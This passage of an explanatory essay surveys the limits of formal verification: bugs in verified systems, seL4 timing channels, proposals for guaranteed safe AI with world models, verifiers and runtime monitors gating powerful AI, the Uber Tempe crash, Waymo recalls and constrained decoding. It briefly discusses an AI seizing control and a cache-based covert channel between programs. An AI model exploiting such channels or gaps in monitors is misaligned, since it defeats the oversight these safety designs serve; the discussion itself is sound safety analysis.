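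Another bug concerned repeated requests. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and a bank's computer should not then make the same payment twice. One of the systems, IronFleet, filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the filter part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Anyone who had read only that the system was "verified" could easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicate requests.

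Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but a larger study of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, suggests the same conclusion. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers over three years. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a formal proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning.

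CompCert also had bugs, all outside the parts its developers had proved correct. Six were in unverified code that prepared programs for translation. One of these made the comparison −1 ≤ x come out false, even though x could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs resulted from CompCert's incomplete description of the hardware. An instruction for a PowerPC processor had room for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the description omitted this limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, though another program caught the error before anyone could run the result.

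A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, despite testing it for about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the bugs found in its front end by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

### Recent cases

AI has made verified software much easier to produce. In one project, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. The proof does not cover files that the library did not compress itself, such as one constructed by an attacker.

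kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the library by feeding it vast numbers of unusual inputs. Over 105 million runs, the library's own code made no memory errors, which are a common source of security holes. The attempt did uncover two bugs. One input could make the program stop working, and no specification ruled this out. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proof assumed to be correct.

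A dispute about cryptographic software is less reassuring. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries whose makers advertised formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. Two months later, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at 16 across six projects. These included wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (assumptions from which false conclusions follow), so some of the faults were in the supposedly proved parts.

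In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen, the company behind the verification tools. He wrote that documentation must state guarantees precisely, without oversimplifying them for a wider audience, and that Cryspen had started revising its own.

### A kernel with no concept of time

The developers of seL4 are unusually explicit about what their proofs leave out. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, and it controls which parts of a computer each program may use. Its developers have proved that its C code does what its specification requires, and for some processors they have extended the proof to the machine code.

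seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. For example, the proofs assume that the hardware works as described, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct on ARM processors, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the system in a good state. The proof that programs cannot leak secrets to each other also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers state that they know this to be false.

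The most important missing channels involve time. Suppose a malicious program can read a password but isn't allowed to send it anywhere. It shares a processor with a spy program, and both use the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The malicious program fills the cache with its own data to send a 1 and leaves the cache alone to send a 0. The spy program then times how long it takes to read its own data, and a slow read means 1. Neither program touches the other's memory, so they break none of the rules that seL4's proofs cover.

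*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification of seL4 "has no concept of time" and so cannot prove anything about timing channels. Researchers had to add concepts to the model, because a more careful proof in the same ontology would not have helped. They also needed processors that let the operating system control caches.

Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, designed such a defence for seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors. The defence either gives each program its own part of a cache or clears the cache before another program runs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the defence worked where the hardware supported it, but that some channels could not be closed because the processors could not clear some of their internal memory. Engineers have since built an experimental processor with the missing features. The proof that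 seL4 prevents timing leaks was still in progress in 2026.

Sison also describes a gap between seL4's proofs and its manual. Programmers read the manual's English descriptions to learn what each command does, but the developers have not yet proved that the formal specification implies those descriptions. Someone can therefore write and verify a program on top of seL4 using assumptions about the kernel that nobody has proved.

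### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal verification from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model contains.
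- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

The approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally. A powerful but opaque AI could design a controller for a power station, and the operators would use it only if the verifier could show that the controller kept the temperature within safe limits. The approach restricts the language in which people judge the AI's proposals, but not the AI's own concepts.

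Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes known scientific models seriously |
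| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The proof holds in every possible world |

A proof at Level 5 needs no facts about the environment, which suits simple components but rules out most useful claims about people or machines. Level 4 would keep the model tied to physics, but the quantum-chemistry example shows that a model can have correct physical laws and still be unreadable. A system can also mix levels, using a stronger model for its sensors than for the people around it.

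People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest that the world model instead allow a set of possible behaviours. For example, a robot's model might let a person walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting which way they will go. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it must keep more than a metre plus its own stopping distance between itself and the person. As in infra-Bayesianism, the guarantee holds only if the set contains what actually happens, so it fails if the person runs at 5 metres per second. But if the set allows every conceivable speed, the robot can't move at all when someone is nearby.

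Specifying safety is also difficult. Engineers can already write precise specifications for avoiding collisions, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete. Young suggests relying on physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

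Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute for "harm" may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it. They therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI rewarded for every degree of cooling has a reason to keep cooling a reactor forever, but an AI required to keep it below 300 degrees has no reason to cool it further once it is safely under that limit. Such specifications give the AI less reason to sacrifice whatever they omit. However, the AI may still pursue some other goal within the rules and damage unlisted things in the process.

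### How small errors add up

The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how this weakens a guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system really meets its specification is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that takes one step a second would reach 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. The actual probability of safety could be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof would guarantee only 37%. A guarantee of 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

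Supporting an error rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test steps without an error. As with the sample of chatbot conversations, 1,000 steps without an error are compatible with a rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would give the system only a 5% chance of completing another 1,000 steps without one. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the system meets later. If the ontology lacks a concept that matters only in unfamiliar situations, the omission might cause no errors during testing.

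Shorter guarantees are easier to obtain. With the same error rate of 0.001, the guarantee for 100 steps is 90%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But ten successive periods of 100 steps reduce the total guarantee to 37%, unless someone uses the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

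### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that proofs about symbols cannot establish that the symbols match the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this could not guarantee a safe landing, which also depended on the parachute, the weather and the electronics. The critics expect the same problem with AI, and say its most worrying dangers involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are far harder to model than a spacecraft.

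A model also needs accurate data about the current state of what it describes. Even a perfect theory of biology could not predict how a new virus would affect a particular patient without a lot of information about that patient. Critics add that AI may become good enough to build such models only after it has become dangerous. A customer would also have to trust that their machine matches the one the proof describes, with no faulty parts or hidden changes.

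The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates promise too much. The speaker argues that proving an AI safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because one must then show that the model is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk also considers a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that whatever they make is safe for people. Such a proof would require an enormous advance in biology, because biologists do not know what much of the material in human cells does.

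Dalrymple and colleagues also give a narrower example, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, because engineers can give the machine a list of forbidden sequences and prove that it rejects them. But the list is a closed vocabulary, so the machine would reliably block smallpox but might readily make a new virus that was just as deadly. Such a proof would be useful if people understood that it covers only the sequences on the list.

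Dalrymple and colleagues generally reply to doubts about world models by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. For instance, a company that tests a chatbot before release assumes that its users will behave roughly like its testers. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The researchers also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to seize control only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work, in which case people should be able to build an accurate model too.

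I find the point about explicit assumptions the stronger of these.

The seL4 developers' list let researchers see that timing was missing and start working on it. But most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from assumptions nobody had questioned, such as that a request arrives in one piece. Writing down a world model shows reviewers the assumptions it contains, but they still have to notice what it leaves out. The argument about predictability is weaker, because an AI may understand the world through concepts nobody has managed to write into a formal model.

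Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a safeguard for when the model fails. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and, if they didn't match, hand control to a simpler backup system. A self-driving car can't switch itself off on a motorway, so its backup would have to bring it to a safe stop, and would need its own proof based on weaker assumptions about the road.

A monitor can detect something the model leaves out, as long as it affects a quantity the monitor measures. If a robot's wheels turn normally but the robot moves half as far as predicted, the monitor can trigger the backup even if the model doesn't include ice. But a monitor that checks only the contents of a computer's memory can't detect a timing leak. The backup must also act before the damage is done.

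### ARIA's search for a more general language

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

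In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the programme's mathematical tools.

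*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, adds that the programme turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time. ARIA did not attribute either change to a failure of world models and said its confidence in the programme's vision was unchanged.

The revised plan treats the choice of a formal language as an open research problem. Engineers already have many modelling languages, each suited to different things. In a power grid, for example, voltages vary continuously, switches are either open or closed, and demand is partly random. Ammann argues that building any single modelling language into the tools would limit their uses. The programme is instead looking for a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which people can define, combine and refine specialised languages.

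Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. A database can hold any table its users define, but a hospital whose tables have no column for allergies still has no record of them. A meta-ontology would likewise let people or AIs describe many more systems, but they would still have to decide what each description includes. Lean's users also have to decide what to define, but their definitions do not have to match a physical system such as a power grid.

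The programme therefore also funds tools for checking the descriptions themselves. As AI takes over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The tools would help by looking for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and monitoring whether a running system still fits its model.

Some evidence suggests that the more modest goals are achievable. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, among them a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple suggested that a first demonstration could be a verified firewall protecting connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall handles digital messages in known formats, so its designers can describe its inputs far more completely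 than a city or a patient. Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against rules

Companies can already use formal logic to check what language models write. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, turn a document such as an employer's leave policy into a list of variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into those variables, and a logic program checks them against the rules.

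Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time staff who have worked for at least 12 months, and a full-time nurse with 14 months' service asks about leave. The service returns "valid" if the chatbot says she qualifies and "invalid" if it says she does not. It returns "satisfiable" if the answer could be true or false depending on unstated facts, and "impossible" if the statements contradict each other or the rules do.

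The service also has results for cases it cannot settle. "Translation ambiguous" means the text has more than one plausible translation, and "too complex" means the check would take too long. "No translations" means the service could not express some or all of the text in the policy's variables, perhaps because the text is about something else or because the policy lacks a necessary variable. These results work as escape values that distinguish an unclear question from one the vocabulary does not cover, a distinction many closed systems fail to make.

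But they depend on the translation step. Suppose an agency supplies a nurse who works 40 hours a week at the hospital, and the policy has no variable for agency staff. The service should report that it could not translate this detail. But if the language model records her only as "full-time", the logic program may correctly conclude from the rules that she qualifies for leave, even though the hospital does not employ her. The service can also return "no translations" for part of an answer and "valid" for the rest, so a customer who looks only for "valid" could miss the warning.

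## Self-driving cars and objects outside their categories

Amazon's service can report that part of an answer doesn't translate into its variables, but a moving car has to steer or brake for whatever is in front of it, including objects its designers gave it no category for. Many automated driving systems sort the objects they detect into types, such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and use the type to predict where each object will go next. Investigators have documented one failure of this method in unusual detail.

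### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the software's records.

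The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, for anything unknown, "other". It predicted the object's path from where it had been so far and from a goal assigned to its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either, but the software could predict their paths from their past movement as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

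Whenever the software changed an object's label, it ignored the object's earlier tracking history. The table shows how it labelled the woman. The "next lane" is the one to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
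| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving. Each new label left it with only one, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal assigned to that label led the software to predict that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, when she was actually crossing it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

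The software registered an emergency only then. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to step in. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

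### How much the categories explain

The correct category was on the software's list, but the software never applied it to her. Instead, it forced her into the vehicle and bicycle categories, and it made the errors much worse by discarding her tracking history each time the label changed. The escape value for unknown objects did not help, because the software assumed that such objects would stay where they were.

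The NTSB also blames a design that made no provision for jaywalkers. Uber could have foreseen the problem. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operators' training covered jaywalking, but nobody had included it among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians.

Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The new version also had other changes, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

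A system with a short list of object types might also have prevented the crash. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, but Uber turned it off during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

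The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than the late recognition of danger. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the software's maximum force would have reduced its speed to about 18 mph at impact if that force had taken effect at once. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph.

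The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash, and looked up again with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, also contributed.

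The handling of categories therefore explains most of the software's delay, but the crash also required the failure or removal of several other protections.

### Limiting where a car may drive

Developers can reduce surprises by restricting where and when a car drives itself. The permitted roads, areas, speeds and weather make up its operational design domain. Uber's cars in Tempe could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software limited self-driving to the mapped routes, while the operator was responsible for following the weather limits.

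An operational design domain is a list of conditions and can omit something important. The Tempe crash happened inside Uber's domain, on a dry, lit road along a mapped route, at a permitted speed.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed. The Tempe crash fits this description, since the software reported no sensor or system failures. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

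Developers identify what triggers the dangerous behaviour in known hazardous scenarios, such as low sun that blinds a camera, then improve the system or exclude those conditions from its operating domain. They also use road tests, simulation and analysis to find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as they can, so that they can treat those the same way.

Developers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will turn up, much as the naturalist estimated the chance of catching a new species of beetle. If 20 kinds of odd event have each occurred exactly once in a million miles of driving, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is about 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. But discovering a new kind of event achieves little unless someone acts on it. Uber already knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but it didn't design its system to account for them.

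### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. It has filed several recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Such a recall usually means a software update or a new restriction, and the cars may stay in service.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while they were still flashing. The software could recognise school buses, but it also had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

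Another recall followed an incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, but slowed down and kept going. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This reduced the danger before Waymo had a permanent remedy.

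Road construction has been harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, the company had installed software meant to correct both faults.

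The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo said none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

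California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's concern about "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

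California also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. This case may be closer to a missing concept, because overtaking the police cars looks reasonable if a system can represent them only as slow vehicles. The published accounts do not establish how Waymo's software represented them. The second November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

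In the school-bus and flood cases, the software detected the bus or the flooding but responded badly, so adding a category to its list would not have been enough. The construction cases seem to involve problems with both recognition and priorities.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers. Even if this figure is accurate, the cars could still be unusually dangerous in construction zones, because such zones make up a small part of all driving.

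### Detecting objects without naming them

Some developers try to make cars less dependent on categories by having them detect obstacles without first identifying them. Lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with laser light. Software can divide the space around the car into small blocks, use these measurements to mark each block as occupied or empty, and estimate how the contents of the occupied blocks are moving. The car can then avoid a sofa in the road even if its software has no category for furniture.

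Open-vocabulary perception also lets the software name unfamiliar objects. Engineers train a model on a very large set of images paired with text. The model can then compare part of a camera image with a phrase such as "a person pushing a bicycle", even without labelled examples of that category.

Ordinary detectors perform poorly on objects missing from their training data. CODA, a collection of 1,500 unusual driving scenes published in 2022, contains many such objects. Detectors trained on standard driving data achieved an average recall of at most 12.8% on it, where 100% would mean finding and accurately outlining every object. A detector designed to find unfamiliar objects was also unreliable. These results predate the current generation of models, so they are better evidence of the problem than of how well cars perform now.

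It is harder to show that generic or open-vocabulary detection prevents crashes, because companies often change several parts of their software together, as Uber did after Tempe. Detecting an unknown object is also only a first step. In the Tempe crash, Uber's lidar picked out the woman as "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, and full braking could have stopped the car in about 2.1 seconds. The software needed to track her movement regardless of how it labeled her.

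Generic detection can also cause unnecessary braking. A system that cannot distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block may brake hard for both, and the car behind may not stop in time. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

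A closed freeway lane is a different problem, because the road between the cones may be empty. A map of occupied space could correctly show that a car would fit there, but the software must also treat a row of cones as a signal to stay out. An open-vocabulary model might recognise "a lane closed for construction", but the software would still have to give the closure enough priority over other hazards. Failing to do so was one of the faults Waymo tried to correct in June.

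### What incident records leave out

Recall reports describe failures but usually not how often cars handled the same situation correctly. Seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. If the company's cars had encountered 700 such closures that day, the failure rate would have been 1%, but with 70,000 closures it would have been 0.01%. When a car safely avoids an object its designers never considered, there is usually no public record.

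Recall reports can miss failures too. Waymo found the first known school-bus incident, which had not led to a citation, through its own monitoring. A widely shared video drew attention to the car that tried to pass the police. An incident with no witnesses, no damage and no unusual signal in the company's data could easily go unnoticed.

Even a reported failure may be hard to interpret. In explaining the May incidents, Waymo did not specify which cars failed to recognise the construction zone and which recognised it but gave it too little priority. The first fault calls for better perception and the second for better decisions. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could trace the errors in labelling and prediction because it had a detailed record of both, which the public recall reports lack.

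## Language models held to a fixed format or menu

Unlike a car's perception software, a language model can use ordinary words to describe a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Programmers often restrict its answers anyway because another program has to read them, and a program that takes an urgency level from 1 to 5 can't use a paragraph about the patient. They can ask for the right format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking any output that doesn't fit.

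### How the mask works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Constrained decoding works as follows:

1. A program tracks the text so far and works out which tokens the format allows next.
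2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

If the required answer looks like {"urgency": 3}, the first token has to open the curly bracket, and once the model reaches the number, only the digits 1 to 5 remain. In symbols, let P(*s*) be the model's probability for token *s*, given the text so far, and let *V* be the set of tokens the format allows. The masked probability is

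P_C(*s*) = P(*s*) ÷ *Z* if *s* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise,

where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in *V*.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) separates constraints by what they restrict. A format constraint fixes the layout but lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer, for example to a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the model's reasoning, for example by making it start with "Let's think step by step". The triage program's four categories would be a validity constraint, while a form with an open text box would have only a format constraint.

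### When masking helps and when it guarantees an error

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking an answer cannot make the model less accurate under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning that precedes the answer must stay the same, and the constraint must allow the correct answer. Let *Z*\* be the product of the *Z* values at each step of writing the correct answer. Masking changes the probability of that answer from P to

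P ÷ *Z*\*.

Each *Z* is at most 1, so *Z*\* is too, and dividing the probability by *Z*\* cannot make it smaller. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.60, another allowed answer 0.20 and forbidden answers the remaining 0.20. Then *Z*\* is 0.80, and masking raises the correct answer's probability to 0.75.

A model cannot answer correctly if the constraint excludes the correct answer. Suppose a model reads the notes on the exhausted woman and gives "exhaustion" a probability of 0.90, "shortness of breath" 0.07 and "chest pain" 0.03, but the form offers only the last two. Masking removes "exhaustion" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.70 and 0.30, so the model appears fairly confident that she is short of breath. It would produce the same figures for a patient whose symptoms really did point to shortness of breath with a probability of 0.70. The same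 mechanism can lead a model to invent a fact when the form requires one it lacks.

*Z* would distinguish these two patients, since it is 0.10 for the exhausted woman and 1 for the other. Software could record a low *Z* as a warning, although it can also mean that the model merely preferred another wording, such as "breathlessness".

Blocking a word does much less harm when the list contains a word with a similar meaning. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points across four models, and the best still classified 85.8% of the reviews correctly.

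Masking one token at a time can also change which allowed answer is most likely. Suppose the form offers "chest pain" and "injury", and the model gives "chest infection" a probability of 0.60, "injury" 0.35 and "chest pain" 0.05. The first word is then "chest" with probability 0.65 or "injury" with 0.35, and the mask allows both. After "chest" it allows only "pain", so "chest pain" ends up with 0.65, although the model had given "injury" seven times the probability of "chest pain". The theorem still holds, because neither allowed answer has become less probable. Removing "chest infection" first and then rescaling the probabilities of the two complete answers left would have given "injury" 0.875. Researchers have developed methods that approximate this second result, because calculating it exactly takes too much computation.

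### Do formats make models reason worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to use a structured format such as JSON, a common way of storing data in labelled fields. dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways. Many researchers still assumed that masking caused the loss of accuracy and tried to improve the masking.

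In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this assumption by separating the request for a format from its enforcement. They gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered freely, with a prompt that asked for one of four formats, or with the same prompt and a mask that enforced the format. Six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and four were available only through their developers' services.

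On the reasoning problems, requesting a format alone lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format compared, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, 36 of them even without masking. Masking raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but did not make the answers more accurate.

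Writing quality also fell when models had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An AI judge gave their work lower marks even after the researchers removed the typesetting commands, so the markup was not the only cause.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and on average they did slightly better, so requiring a format does not always make reasoning worse. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in the XML format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it mainly on that format.

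In their October 2026 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the prompt causes most of the loss, but that masking improved results. They tested eleven open models, keeping the prompt and expected format the same in each comparison. Models with both format and validity constraints did at least as well as models without them.

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, on a task in which models join the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya". A constraint that required exactly four letters changed this to "oyaa". The model that gained 17.4 points gained nothing from a constraint on format alone. The benefit came from telling it something about the answer, and designers of less artificial tasks often know much less about what a correct answer looks like.

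The two studies also score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, because a program could not read it, while Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from badly formatted text. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one model scored 0% on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when constraints enforced it, mainly because it almost never produced the required format without them. Masking can therefore make more answers usable without improving the reasoning behind them.

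Constraints on the reasoning itself had mixed results. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%. The theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because it applies only when the reasoning stays the same.

### Valid answers that are wrong

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the theorem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry had a valid format and 91.5% were correct. When a mask enforced the same set of fields, every entry still had a valid format, but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar would have accepted.

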